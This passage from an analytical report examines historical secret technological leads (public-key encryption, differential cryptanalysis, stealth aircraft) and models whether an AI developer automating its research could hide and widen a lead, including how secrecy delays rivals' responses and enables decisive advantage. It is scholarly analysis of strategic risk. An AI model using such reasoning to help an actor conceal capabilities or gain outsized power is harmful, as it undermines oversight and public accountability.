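Ellis set out his proof in a secret report in January 1970. In what we now call public-key encryption, the recipient makes a public key, which anyone can use to encipher a message, and a private key, which is needed to decipher it. Ellis's proof relied on look-up tables far too large to build, and GCHQ spent almost four years looking for a practical version. Some of Ellis's colleagues thought the idea was "crazy", according to Chalkdust's *In conversation with Clifford Cocks*. Cocks, who had just left a doctorate in number theory, heard about the problem from his mentor within six weeks of joining GCHQ and worked out the basis of a solution overnight. He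 thinks it helped that he hadn't realised how many people had tried.

*A Note on 'Non-Secret Encryption'* (Cocks, 1973) describes his method. The recipient picks two large primes, P and Q, and sends out their product, N. The sender raises the message (a number smaller than N) to the power N, divides by N and sends the remainder. The recipient can reverse this quickly using P and Q, but anyone who knows only N would have to factorise it first, which takes impossibly long if the primes are large enough.

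If the primes are 3 and 5, N is 15. A message of 7 becomes 13, the remainder when 7 to the power 15 is divided by 15. The recipient, who knows the primes, works out that 13 cubed leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 5, and that 13 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 3. The only number below 15 that leaves both of these remainders is 7.

The note is a few hundred words long, and a mathematician could have read it and used the method the same day. A couple of months later, Cocks's colleague Malcolm Williamson described a related scheme in *Non-Secret Encryption Using a Finite Field*, and he later found a simpler way for two people to agree on a key in public.

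The academics Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman suggested the general idea at a conference in June 1976 and published the same key exchange as Williamson's that November. In April 1977 Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman of MIT described essentially the same method as Cocks, now known as RSA. GCHQ's lead lasted a little over six years for the idea and less than three and a half for the working method. GCHQ did not disclose its work until 1997.

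All of the catch-up time in this case came before the leader had shown what it could do, whereas in the bomb and satellite races almost all of it came after. The academics did not know that anyone was ahead of them, yet they closed the gap about as fast as the Soviet Union matched the American hydrogen bomb. This is evidence against relying on rivals to take longer when they don't know that a technology is possible.

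The academics were also faster. They took ten months to get from the conference paper to RSA, while GCHQ took three years and ten months to get from Ellis's proof to Cocks's method. That is only one comparison, and GCHQ might have needed only a night if someone had described the problem to a number theorist in 1970. But few people hear about a secret problem, and the right person may not be among them. Cocks himself learned of RSA from *Scientific American*. As chief mathematician, he later pushed for closer ties with universities and set up an institute whose researchers spend half their time on GCHQ's problems.

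GCHQ made little use of its lead. It told its allies about the method and considered using it, but decided, correctly in Cocks's view, that it needed too much computation to be practical on the computers of the time. The cryptographer Bruce Schneier is harsher, writing in *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption* that GCHQ's mathematicians "never understood its significance". He points out that the first military device to use public-key encryption, a secure telephone, came only in the mid-1980s, long after academics had developed the field. Despite its six-year head start on the central idea, GCHQ also missed some of the schemes that academics went on to invent, although Ellis says that one of them, based on a puzzle called the knapsack problem, was not very secure.

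### Differential cryptanalysis at IBM and the NSA

The other cryptographic lead lasted much longer. Around 1974, a team at IBM designed the cipher that became the Data Encryption Standard (DES), with technical advice from the National Security Agency (NSA), GCHQ's American counterpart. Don Coppersmith, a member of the team, revealed in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* (1994) that the designers already knew about differential cryptanalysis, a powerful way of attacking ciphers.

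A cipher like DES combines each message with a secret key many times over, which makes a single message hard to trace. Differential cryptanalysis compares two messages, a and b. Their difference, written a ⊕ b, marks the positions where their bits differ. If the cipher combines both messages with the same key k, the difference stays the same, because (a ⊕ k) ⊕ (b ⊕ k) = a ⊕ b. The attacker therefore knows the difference without knowing the key.

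DES then passes the result through look-up tables that turn six bits into four, and some differences come out more often than others. For one table and one input difference, eight of the 32 possible input pairs produce the same output difference, while an even spread over the 16 possible output differences would give two. An attacker who chains these biases through the 16 rounds of DES can predict how some pairs of messages will differ at the end. When a pair differs as predicted, the attacker learns something about the key.

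The IBM team chose the cipher's tables to keep these biases small, so an attacker would have to get the target to encipher more than 100 trillion chosen messages, which is not feasible. IBM and the government published the cipher in full but not the reasons for its design. After talking to the NSA, they decided that publishing the reasons would reveal the technique, which worked against many ciphers, and weaken the American advantage over other countries.

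Academics put the technique together between 1988 and 1990, so the lead lasted 14 to 16 years. Bert den Boer used some of the ideas to break a Japanese cipher called FEAL in 1988. Shamir demonstrated an attack on a shortened DES in 1989 without explaining it, and Sean Murphy published the method in 1990. *Differential Cryptanalysis of the Data Encryption Standard*, by Biham and Shamir, still presented it as a new type of attack.

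Outsiders knew for most of that time that IBM was holding something back. Many suspected a trap door, a hidden weakness that would let the NSA read messages. Some studied the published tables and worked out several of the design rules. The tables showed the effects of the secret, but these outsiders were looking for a flaw, and the tables were odd because they were unusually strong. Knowing that IBM had a secret didn't help them much because they were wrong about what kind of secret it was.

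Governments hid both of the leads in cryptography, and each idea fit in a few pages, yet one lead lasted about four times as long as the other. The difference may be partly due to how many people outside government were working on each problem. Cocks says that hardly anyone outside government worked on cryptography professionally in 1973. With so few people in the field, luck probably played a large part in when each rediscovery happened.

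### Stealth aircraft

A stealth aircraft reflects so little radar energy that defenders struggle to detect it. American engineers were designing the first one, the F-117, in the 1970s. China did not put its first stealth fighter, the J-20, into service until 2017, even though everyone had known for years that such aircraft were possible and China had unusually good access to American work. One F-117 crashed in Serbia in 1999, and China obtained the wreck. Chinese hackers broke into Pentagon servers in 2007, 2009 and 2011 and copied about fifty terabytes of data, including designs for stealth fighters.

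Gilli and Gilli argue that the J-20 was nevertheless inferior to the F-22, which had entered service in 2005. Its small forward wings made it easier to see on radar from the front. China spent about $22 billion on fighter engines between 2010 and 2015, but the engine it intended for the J-20 exploded in a ground test in 2015, and the aircraft flew with weaker engines.

They attribute this to the growing complexity of weapons. A combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s and about 300,000 in the 2010s. Each part can interfere with others, so the number of possible faults grows much faster than the number of parts. Three screws that stick out by less than an eighth of an inch can make a stealth aircraft visible to radar. In *Andrea and Mauro Gilli on Why China Can’t Steal Its Way* (Gady 2019), Mauro Gilli gives other examples of small faults that matter, including slightly too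 much chloroform in the water used to rinse new welds.

Engineers learn to avoid such mistakes by making them, and most of what they learn is tacit knowledge, which they cannot put into a blueprint. A thief gets the design without the experience, and the design may be out of date or make no sense to anyone who wasn't there when the engineers chose it. The F-117 shows how specialised that experience is. Kelly Johnson, Lockheed's most celebrated designer, thought the aircraft would never fly. Its shape was so unstable that it could fly only with software that constantly adjusted the controls, and that software built on more than twenty years of work.

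Gilli and Gilli's figures can also support a milder conclusion, that stolen designs seem to have saved China little time but it didn't fall further behind. The F-22 and the J-20 each took about twenty years from the start of the project to service. China started some twelve to fourteen years later and finished twelve years later. The gap would be wider if one counted the years China would need to bring the J-20 up to the F-22's standard. Gilli and Gilli put China's saving at 14 to 20 percent per aircraft, but the prices they quote ($100 to $120 million for the J-20 against $143 million for the F-22) imply 16 to 30 percent. The price of each aircraft is also a poor guide to what China saved on research, where copying ought to help most.

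Robert Farley, a professor who debated the article with them, accepted in The Diplomat's *From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth* (2019) that they had a strong case for the most advanced weapons, but objected that much of the military technology that spreads is considerably easier to master. He also noted, according to The Diplomat's *China’s Rise and Modern Military Technology* (2019), that China was behind the United States in stealth but ahead of every other country. So theft and imitation may have helped China a lot relative to other followers, even if they did not let it catch the leader. Because the evidence stops in early 2019, it can give only a minimum length for the American lead.

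Rivals can also make a lead less valuable without copying anything. The Gillis acknowledge in War on the Rocks that better radar and signal processing have reduced some of the advantages of early stealth aircraft.

### What separates short leads from long ones

| Lead | Did rivals know to look? | How much tacit skill did copying take? | Did the lead feed further research? | Time until a rival matched it |
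|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Dreadnought* | Yes | Some | Some, through experience | 3 to 5 years |
| Public-key encryption (working method) | No | Little | No | 3 years 4 months |
| Differential cryptanalysis | They knew of a secret but misjudged it | Little | Once, in designing DES | 14 to 16 years |
| F-22 stealth fighter | Yes | A great deal | Some, through experience | More than 12 years |

Whether rivals knew to look does not explain well how long these leads lasted. China knew what it was chasing and took longer to catch up than the academics who did not know GCHQ was ahead of them. Diffie and Hellman did not need a large financial commitment to do their work. Knowing that something works probably matters most when catching up is very expensive, because a government will not spend heavily on something that may not work.

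Tacit skill is a better explanation, and the most plausible reason why Germany could match a battleship in a few years but China could not match a fighter in twenty. It does not explain why the lead in differential cryptanalysis lasted, since the technique took hardly any special skill once someone had the idea.

The effect of feedback is the hardest to judge, because none of these leads had much of it. Knowing the attack helped IBM design a stronger cipher, but that cipher did not help anyone find the next attack. Engineers use their experience with one aircraft to build the next, but this feedback takes decades. Britain had five decades of experience behind the *Dreadnought*, and Germany was still able to build its own dreadnoughts.

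So premise 1, that past secret leads eroded within a few years, fits many cases but is false as a general rule. According to premise 2, leads eroded because rivals could copy the leader and because the lead did not speed up the leader's next advance. The comparison between battleships and stealth fighters supports the point about copying. The point about feedback remains untested, since a fair test would require comparing these leads with one that had strong feedback. The cases do suggest that a lead without strong feedback can last for more than a decade if copying is hard enough or if nobody else happens to have the idea.

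### The leads missing from the record

Famous technological races are a biased sample, because a race usually becomes famous when someone catches up. If 100 secret leads began in 1970 and each had a 5 percent chance every year of being matched by a rival, they would last 20 years on average. A historian writing in 1980 who counted only the leads that had already ended would find about 40 of them, with an average length of about five years. The historian would miss the other 60, which would still be secret, and conclude that leads end quickly.

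In cryptography this bias is close to official policy. Ellis writes that agencies normally allow publication only once secrecy clearly has no further benefit. GCHQ disclosed its work twenty years after RSA, and Coppersmith disclosed his four years after the academics had published. We know about these two leads because other people had already caught up. Schneier adds that outsiders still could not tell whether the NSA had found public-key encryption on its own, as it had sometimes claimed.

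There is also some bias in the other direction, toward leads that lasted. History books rarely mention a company that was six months ahead and then lost its lead, while a secret kept for decades makes a good story when it comes out. Mansfield's survey didn't select cases for being famous, and it gives the shortest times of all. But it can't include secrets that were still safe when he asked, and the people most likely to know of them had strong reasons not to tell him.

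## What happens to a lead when the technology speeds up its own development

No historical case is a fair test of a lead with strong feedback, but arithmetic can show what follows from given assumptions. Worked figures below that have no source are this report's own illustrations, not forecasts.

### Hoarded ideas and clock time

In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) uses a toy model to argue that one AI project could pull away from everyone else without innovating faster than the rest of the world combined. Critics had objected that it would have to innovate that fast, which seemed absurd. In the model, several projects look for ideas, and each project either publishes or hoards what it finds. Every project can use all the published ideas plus its own hoard. Because the leader already has everything the world publishes, its lead grows as long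 as it adds to its hoard a little faster than the runner-up does. The lead grows much faster if having more ideas also helps a project find new ones.

*Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* keeps the original model but withdraws its conclusion, because the same lead in ideas amounts to less clock time when research speeds up. If everyone starts finding ideas ten times as fast, a three-year lead requires hoarding ten times as many ideas.

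His example of two cars on a ramp illustrates the same point. Suppose each car gains 2 metres per second of speed every second until it reaches 30 metres per second, and the second car starts three seconds after the first. When the second car starts, the first is 9 metres ahead. Once both are at full speed, they are 90 metres apart, but the second car still passes every lamp post exactly three seconds after the first car does.

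Both the leader and the follower learn from published research. Suppose the leader gains 10 ideas a month, 9 from published work and 1 of its own, while the follower gains 9.8, of which 0.8 are its own. If the leader is 98 ideas ahead, the follower is ten months behind. If all research, public and private, then runs ten times as fast for a year, the leader adds 2 ideas a month to its advantage and ends the year 122 ahead. But the follower now gains 98 ideas a month, so it would reach the leader's current position in about five weeks. The leader's advantage in time has fallen by almost nine-tenths, even though its advantage in ideas has grown by about a quarter. To stay ten months ahead, it would have needed an advantage of 980 ideas. Kokotajlo thought that keeping a three-year lead through such a period would be almost as hard as stretching a three-year lead to thirty years in the twentieth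 century.

A follower that has to build its own AI tools speeds up only as its own development advances, so it stays the same amount of time behind the leader. If it can rent tools as good as the leader's, it gets the speedup at an earlier stage of development than the leader did, and the time gap shrinks. A laboratory that keeps its best systems to itself pushes its rivals towards building their own tools.

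Most real cases would be a mixture. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models this with one number for how strongly each developer's advances feed its own next advance, and another for how much it gains from each rival. For closed laboratories, the first number is high and the second is low. Kokotajlo guessed that a company doing 30 percent of the relevant research at the start of a transition lasting several years would probably have enough of a lead to dominate.

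### How software speeds up its own improvement

The car example assumes that progress accelerates, but progress in AI research might not. Let A be the level of a developer's software, measured so that A doubles when the same chips can do the work of twice as many AI researchers. Once AI does all the research, research effort is proportional to A.

The returns to software research, r, are the number of times A doubles when cumulative research effort doubles once. Doubling A once therefore takes 2^(1/r) times the cumulative effort, and each doubling needs 2^(1/r) times as much work as the one before. The workforce has meanwhile doubled, so the time per doubling changes by a factor of 2^(1/r) ÷ 2, which equals 2^(1/r − 1). The growth rate changes by the inverse of that factor, which gives the growth equation:

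growth rate of A = a constant × A^(1 − 1/r)

If r is 1, the exponent is zero and the growth rate stays constant. If r is below 1, growth slows as A rises, and if r is above 1, it speeds up. In the opening section's example of researchers writing papers, r was about 0.63 when each doubling took three times as many papers as the last, so growth slowed. When each doubling took 1.5 times as many, r was about 1.7 and growth sped up.

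Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, simulate progress after full automation with a more general version of this equation, in which each doubling takes 2^(p(1/r − 1)) times as long as the last. Here p allows for researchers getting in each other's way and for a fixed supply of chips for experiments. The equation above sets p to 1, which exaggerates how abruptly the pace changes. Under their middle assumptions, p is 0.3. With r at 2, each doubling would then take 90 percent as long as the one before, compared with 71 percent when p is 1. Whether progress speeds up or slows down depends only on r, and their range for r, 0.4 to 3.6, allows for both.

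### Two identical developers, four months apart

Suppose two developers follow this equation with the same chips and the same r, share nothing, and are four months apart. The follower is always where the leader was four months ago. The capability gap is therefore the factor by which the leader has improved over the last four months:

capability gap = 2^(lag ÷ doubling time)

With a four-month lead, a leader whose capability doubles every four months is twice as capable as the follower. If its capability doubles every month, the lead covers four doublings and the leader is 16 times as capable. If it doubles every half month, the lead covers eight doublings and the leader is 256 times as capable.

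The gap therefore widens if the leader's doublings get shorter and narrows if they get longer. In the table, the leader starts at level 2 and the follower at level 1, and the leader's last doubling took four months.

| Returns to software research (r) | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Gap at the start | Gap after 4 months | Gap after 8 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Twice as long | 2 | 1.5 | 1.3 |
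| 1 | The same | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.71 times as long | 2 | 2.9 | 11.7 |

With r at 0.5, both developers add the same amount every four months. The leader goes from 2 to 3 to 4 and the follower from 1 to 2 to 3, so the ratio between them falls towards 1. With r at 2, the ratio passes 11 within eight months. An observer who knew only the follower's starting pace would estimate that it needed about seven months to reach the leader's starting level. It actually takes four, because the follower speeds up as the leader did.

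Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) makes a similar argument about national economies. If American output is eight times British output and both grow at the same steady rate, the ratio never changes. If growth accelerates with size and the countries neither trade nor copy each other, the larger one eventually produces almost everything. The essay's charts use an equation in which the smaller country follows the same curve as the larger one, a fixed time behind. It would still reach the larger country's present size, but by then it might be a negligible part of the world economy.

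So if the developers are identical and nothing leaks, premise 5 (that the lead grows during the concealment period) holds only when r is above 1, and only for the lead in capability.

### A follower with fewer chips

Real developers are not identical. Suppose both start at the same level on the same day, but the follower has half as many chips, so each doubling takes it twice as long. If r is 1 and the leader doubles every four months, the clock-time lead grows by four months with each doubling the leader completes, reaching 20 months after five doublings.

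Acceleration limits how many months the follower can fall behind. If r is 2 and the leader's first doubling takes four months, the next ones take 2.8, 2 and 1.4 months, and all its doublings, including the first, take less than 14 months in total. The follower takes twice as long to complete the same doublings, so it can never be more than 14 months behind. A stronger feedback loop makes the capability gap far larger but leaves less time for a slower rival to fall behind.

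Rivals could also pool their research. Forethought's essay points out that when growth accelerates with size, the bigger bloc wins, so a country with a quarter of world output would lose ground to a trading bloc with the other three-quarters. In a 2019 essay, Kokotajlo argues that such an alliance would be harder to form in AI research than in trade, because he thinks AI progress depends more on a few talented people talking face to face. If the lead were secret, rivals would also have to find out about it before they could form an alliance against it.

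### What happens at a ceiling

If r stays above 1, software in the equation grows to infinity in a finite time. In the last row of the table, the leader would reach that point before the tenth month. Real software has some limit, because no program will ever let hardware as weak as a pocket calculator's do expert-level work.

If the leader reaches a limit that applies to both developers, the follower reaches it one lag later. If a leader that doubles every month is 16 times ahead when it stops, the gap falls to 8, 4, 2 and 1 over the next four months. A 256-fold gap closes in the same four months if the follower doubles eight times in that period.

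A sudden stop is not very realistic. Davidson and Houlden instead lower r by a fixed amount with each doubling, so it reaches zero at the limit. Suppose the two developers start four months apart at levels 1 and 2, as before. Let r be 2 at level 1, with room for ten doublings from there. The gap rises from 2 to about 9.5 after ten or eleven months, because the leader is still speeding up. It then falls to about 5 by the fourteenth month and to 1.6 by the twentieth. The leader has a large advantage for most of a year and then loses most of it, although the follower is always exactly four months behind.

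The leader may keep an advantage after the gap closes, depending on what it did in the meantime. Kokotajlo and Tom Davidson discussed this in the comments under *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* on the forum LessWrong. Davidson noted that once the burst of software progress ended, a trailing country would have about equally good AI and might have years to catch up in robots and factories. Kokotajlo expected the software and industrial phases to overlap. He thought the leader might already have most of the world's useful industrial capacity by the time a rival had made up a six-month lag. Davidson agreed that a leader who managed this could outgrow the world, but doubted that factories and machines would double in under three months so soon. The growth equation cannot settle this disagreement, because it covers only software on a fixed stock of chips.

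### Adding leaks

So far nothing has passed from the leader to the follower. In *Investment in Humans, Technological Diffusion, and Economic Growth*, Nelson and Phelps (1966) offered two simple models of how new techniques spread. They had noticed that better-educated American farmers took up new methods sooner than their neighbours, and wanted to know what education was worth when technology keeps changing.

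In their first model, the technology in use lags the best available knowledge by a fixed number of years, as with the two cars. They found this unsatisfactory, partly because people should adopt new techniques faster when there is more to gain. In their second model, users close a certain share of the gap each year, so they advance faster when the gap is larger.

That share corresponds to the leak rate, k. Benhabib and Spiegel (2002), in *Human Capital and Technology Diffusion*, added progress that the follower makes on its own. Applying their version to AI developers is this report's step. Let the leader grow at rate g, let the follower grow at g_F without any leaks, and let x be the follower's level as a share of the leader's. Slower growth makes x fall at a rate of (g − g_F) × x. Leaks make it rise at a rate of k × (1 − x). The share stops changing when the two are equal:

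(g − g_F) × x = k × (1 − x)

x = k ÷ (k + g − g_F)

The rates work like continuously compounded interest. A growth rate of 1 a year doubles a quantity in a little over eight months, and a rate of 9 doubles it about every four weeks. At a leak rate of 1 a year, a leader that made no further progress would lose 63 percent of its advantage in a year.

If the leak rate k and the growth difference are both 1, the follower settles at 1 ÷ (1 + 1), or 50 percent of the leader's level. If the leader automates its research and the difference rises to 9 while k stays at 1, the follower settles at 1 ÷ (1 + 9), or 10 percent. But if leaks also become nine times as fast, the follower settles at 9 ÷ (9 + 9), or 50 percent again.

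The table also shows the clock-time lead over a follower that makes no progress of its own. Once the share has settled, the follower grows as fast as the leader, so by Sicherl's rule the lead is the natural logarithm of the gap divided by the growth rate.

| Leader's growth rate (a year) | Leak rate (a year) | Follower's share | Capability gap | Clock-time lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 2 | 8.3 months |
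| 9 | 1 | 10% | 10 | 3.1 months |
| 9 | 3 | 25% | 4 | 1.8 months |
| 9 | 9 | 50% | 2 | 0.9 months |

When research speeds up but leaks don't speed up with it, the capability gap grows fivefold, but the lead in calendar time still falls by more than half. With a faster leader, the follower has more to copy at any moment and learns in a month what used to take it much longer.

In the second row, where leaks continue at their old rate, the follower's share would drop from 50 percent to about 13 percent within three months after the leader speeds up.

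In this model, the follower's share never sinks towards zero, because leaks get stronger without limit as the gap widens. Benhabib and Spiegel compare it with a version in which leaks can add at most k to the follower's growth rate, however far behind it is. Once the leader's growth rate exceeds the follower's growth rate without leaks by more than k, the follower's share sinks towards zero and its lag in clock time grows. With that limit, the follower would end up out of contention in both worked cases with k at 1.

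The data favour that second version, at least for countries. Using figures for 84 countries from 1960 to 1995, Benhabib and Spiegel estimated how much schooling a country needed to gain on the United States in productivity. Of the 27 countries they placed below that threshold, 22 did fall further behind. AI developers differ from countries in that they all employ highly trained people. Which version applies to them probably depends on what leaks. A thief who copies a finished model gets its full ability, however far behind the thief is. A written description of a method helps only a rival that can carry it out, as the Soviet Union found with the American submarine propellers.

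Nelson and Phelps preferred their second model because users adopt a technology faster when they can see that there is more to gain. That reason also weakens when the lead is secret. A follower that doesn't know about the gap has no reason to copy harder as the gap widens, although it would still learn from papers and departing staff.

### Do leaks speed up as much as research?

Much of the disagreement over secret leads is about whether k rises with g. In 2019 Kokotajlo claimed, though not especially confidently, that if technology advanced ten to a hundred times as fast, leaks and successful spying would increase only slightly. In his scenario from that year, a one-year lead narrows to six months partway through because of spying, selling and leaks.

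He expanded on this argument in his exchange with Davidson, saying that reverse engineering a new product would take a rival about as long as ever. If the leader were moving at a hundred times the normal speed, the product would be obsolete before the rival finished. He also expected k itself to fall, because once AI systems do the research, few or no people will know the important secrets and rivals will be unable to place human spies among the researchers.

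Davidson asked why AI would speed up copying less than inventing. Someone who copies starts with clues, such as the product itself or a public demonstration, and then does the same kind of design work as an inventor, so AI that speeds up one should speed up the other. He also suspected that spies and hackers account for only a small part of the spread of technology. He thought OpenAI's sale of its reasoning model o1, and what the company published about the model, had probably mattered more.

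They had been picturing different followers. Davidson had assumed that both sides had similarly capable AI, and Kokotajlo agreed that in that case technology might spread almost a hundred times as fast. Kokotajlo had in mind a follower with only human engineers, or with AI six months out of date during a very rapid advance. Davidson accepted that reverse engineering could plausibly be too slow for such a follower.

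The speed of leaks therefore depends partly on the follower's own AI, and so on the gap between the two developers. If a laboratory's research runs nine times as fast and its rival has tools that speed up copying threefold, the third row of the table applies and the rival settles at a quarter of the leader's level. With r near or below 1, identical developers a few months apart would have similar tools, and leaks would nearly keep pace with research. If r were well above 1, the follower's tools would be far worse than the leader's, and leaks would fall behind as the leader pulled away. A stronger feedback loop therefore also weakens imitation, which makes premises 3 and 4 less independent than they look.

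A leader can use secrecy to close Davidson's main channels, selling and publishing, if it is willing to give up the revenue. A rival that doesn't know how far automation has gone may also put off automating its own research, which would keep its copying at close to human speed.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a follower that starts six months behind. The follower's own research improves as its capability grows, and it also gains knowledge from the leader until it overtakes. In the model, leaks determine how long the follower takes to catch up, and the leader's speed determines whether the leader stays ahead.

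### Races in which the rivals choose their effort

The models so far take each side's effort as given. Economists have long studied races in which firms choose their own effort, asking whether the leader tends to get further ahead ("increasing dominance") or the laggard tends to catch up. Budd, Harris and Vickers (1993), in *A Model of the Evolution of Duopoly*, found that a race between two firms tends to move in whichever direction raises their combined payoff. A dominant firm often earns more than two evenly matched firms combined. In that case, the leader has more to gain by pulling away than the laggard has by drawing level, so the leader works harder. But they also found cases in which the laggard works harder, even though every other effect favours the leader.

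A leader can also pull away when both sides spend the same amount. *Increasing Dominance With No Efficiency Effect* (Cabral, 2000) models two players with equal fixed budgets, who each choose between two lines of research, one slightly more promising than the other. If both choose the same line, they succeed or fail together and the gap stays the same. A laggard that is far behind needs the gap to change, so it tends to choose the less promising line when the leader takes the better one. If the lines succeed 50 and 48 percent of the time, the laggard then has a 24 percent chance of gaining a step and a 26 percent chance of losing one. On average it falls further behind, but it has a chance of catching up that it wouldn't have on the leader's line.

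In Cabral's model, the laggard knows it is behind. A laggard that wrongly believed it was level would have no reason to gamble on the weaker line of research, so hiding a lead might remove this source of dominance. Cabral also conjectures that a leader would find it easier to stay ahead if it could see the laggard's choice before making its own. A laboratory that reads its rivals' papers but publishes none of its own is in roughly that position.

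Rivals can also try to slow the leader down. *Decisive Economic Advantage* describes a simulation in which a leading and a following bloc compete in AI capability, its use in the economy, and computing infrastructure. Across 4,000 combinations of assumptions, the leader's AI income reached 100 times the follower's, with the gap still growing, in 40 to 60 percent of runs. Those percentages depend on the ranges chosen for the inputs, so they are not probabilities. Of the runs that reached this threshold, 96 percent involved AI capability speeding up its own growth. These took a median of about ten years to reach it, though some took only three.

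The follower in the simulation responded only once it noticed the income gap. Its strongest response was to restrict the leader's research and access to computing power. When the gap came from accumulated infrastructure, this prevented a decisive outcome in more than 90 percent of cases, even if the follower waited until it was five times poorer. When the gap came from AI improving itself, the same response worked in only 12 percent of cases. Weak measures taken early worked better than strong ones taken late, so a leader that hid its progress could gain from the delay even if its rivals eventually responded as strongly as they could.

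## How strongly AI research automation compounds today

Premise 3, that AI research automation speeds up the next advance, covers both a one-off speed-up and one that compounds. The speed-up multiplier, m, is how many times faster research goes with automation than without it. The returns to software research, r, determine whether the pace keeps rising. Nobody can yet observe r under full automation, so researchers estimate it from past improvements in algorithms. Most of the measurements that AI companies and their reviewers published in 2026 are of m.

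### Estimating r from past research

Since r is the number of times software doubles when cumulative research doubles, we can estimate it from research that people did without AI. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Eth and Davidson, compares how fast algorithms improved with how fast the research effort behind them grew. The best data are on image recognition, where Epoch AI found that efficiency doubled about every nine months between 2012 and 2022. Epoch used the number of researchers in the field as a proxy for effort, and its median estimate of r is 1.4. At that value, each doubling took about 1.6 times as much research as the last, which is below the threshold of 2 for acceleration. But Epoch's range is 0.8 to 2.4, so even these data don't rule out an r below 1.

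Epoch's central estimates of r for other fields are 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming and 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. For algorithms in general, Eth and Davidson get an r of 4 by dividing a typical improvement of 28 percent a year by the growth in the number of American programmers and computer science graduates, about 7 percent a year. They warn against relying on this figure.

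All of these figures come from years when computing power was growing quickly. Researchers had more chips to test ideas on each year, but the method attributes all of the resulting progress to the researchers. Eth and Davidson's best guess for AI is an r of about 1 to 4 if computing power keeps growing, and about 0.5 to 2 if it doesn't.

Davidson and Houlden reach their middle value of 1.2 by starting from the image-recognition estimate and correcting it five times.

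| Correction | r afterwards |
|---|---|
| None (Epoch's estimate for image recognition) | 1.4 |
| Efficient training also produces more capable models | 2.8 |
| Models also improve after training, through fine-tuning and better prompting | 4 |
| Chips for experiments stop growing | 3 |
| No new scales of hardware arrive with easy ideas to pick | 1.7 |
| Returns get worse by 2030 as software nears its limits | 1.2 |

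The corrections change r far more than the uncertainty in most of the data does, and they involve a good deal of judgement. The first correction accounts for the fact that a laboratory that learns to train models twice as efficiently can use the saved computing power to train a more capable model, which is worth more than an extra copy of the old one. Small machine-learning experiments suggest that this is worth about 1.7 doublings in the number of AI researchers, while studies of human productivity suggest about 2.5. Davidson and Houlden use 2. Using 1.7 instead, with everything else unchanged, lowers the final r to 1.0.

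They put the chance that progress accelerates after full automation, at least initially, at about 60 percent. This follows from spreading their probability evenly over the logarithm of r between 0.4 and 3.6, which puts 58 percent of it above 1. Eth and Davidson's range of 0.5 to 2, treated the same way, would give even odds. The historical data seem to leave the question open, with perhaps a slight lean towards acceleration.

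An r below 1 would still allow a burst of progress. Eth and Davidson consider a case where r is 0.7 and software doubles in a month when full automation arrives. The next four doublings would take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so software would improve about thirtyfold in a little under a year.

### Experiments need chips

AI researchers test ideas by training models, and a laboratory with a million automated researchers would still have only so many chips to share among them. Davidson and Houlden express this as

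research input = L^α × C^(1 − α)

where L is the amount of thinking that goes into research, C is the computing power for experiments and α is 0.5 in their middle case. They define full automation as replacing every human researcher with 30 equally able AI systems that each think 30 times as fast. L then rises 900-fold. With C fixed, research input would rise by the square root of 900, which is 30, but they reduce this to 15 because researchers working in parallel get in each other's way. After considering surveys and other methods as well, they settle on a more cautious initial speed-up of 8, with a range of 2 to 32.

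This formula assumes that the elasticity of substitution between thinking and chips, which measures how easily one can replace the other, is exactly 1. Extra researchers therefore always help, however few chips each of them has. Davidson and Houlden call this assumption important. If the elasticity were 0.5 and the two inputs were equally important at the start, a 900-fold increase in thinking would not quite double research input, and no larger increase could more than double it. Compounding would then stop almost immediately, regardless of what r had been while chips were growing.

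Researchers disagree about how long the loop could continue. Erdil and Barnett (2025), whom Davidson and Houlden cite among the sceptics, doubt that a software intelligence explosion could improve algorithms more than about tenfold. Davidson and Houlden expect several tenfold improvements. Eth and Davidson think AI systems could find ways around a shortage of chips. More efficient software reduces the computing power each experiment needs, and small experiments can sometimes replace large ones. OpenAI, for example, predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. Automated researchers could also check experiments for bugs before running them, and stop each one as soon as the answer was clear.

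*AI 2027*, a detailed forecast of rapid AI progress, surveyed AI researchers, who said they would slow down by about 40 percent if they had a tenth of their chips. Davidson and Houlden's formula, with α at 0.5, predicts 68 percent. The researchers therefore seem to think that chips matter less than the formula implies, which is a little evidence for the argument that automation compounds. But they were guessing about a situation most of them have probably never faced, and losing nine-tenths of their chips is a much smaller change than sharing them among 900 times as much labour.

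### Training runs and people

Even with plenty of chips, training takes time. If each generation of AI researcher needs a training run of about three months, the loop can repeat only about four times a year. Eth and Davidson expect this to delay an explosion but not prevent it, because a laboratory can use part of each efficiency gain to shorten its runs. In their example, a laboratory whose software becomes 30 times as efficient makes its runs three times shorter and uses the remaining tenfold gain to train a larger model. When Davidson and Houlden added retraining to their simulation, their broad conclusions didn't change. Both works assume that runs can keep getting shorter, but nobody has shown that they can.

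Until automation is complete, people are a bottleneck too. By Amdahl's law, the parts of a job that don't speed up limit how much faster the whole job can go. If AI does half the work ten times as fast and people do the other half at the old pace, the whole job goes only 1.8 times as fast. The Decoder reports that human review of code has become the new bottleneck at Anthropic. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* describes a company study in which AI agents spent about 80 percent of their session time waiting for a person to respond. The share of interactive sessions spent setting up, directing and supervising AI rose from 10 percent in autumn 2025 to 22 percent in spring 2026.

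The same figures suggest that agents have unused capacity. An agent that waits for most of its session could do several times as much if it needed less direction, so greater autonomy might speed up research even if the models became no better at the work itself.

### What AI companies report about themselves

AI systems have become better at research tasks. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) cites CORE-Bench, a test in which a model gets the code and data behind a published paper and has to reproduce the results. Success rates rose from about 20 percent in 2024 to near the maximum fifteen months later. Few tests of this kind are still hard enough to show further progress. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026) that the abilities relevant to AI research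 were also getting harder to measure. Their evidence comes from public models.

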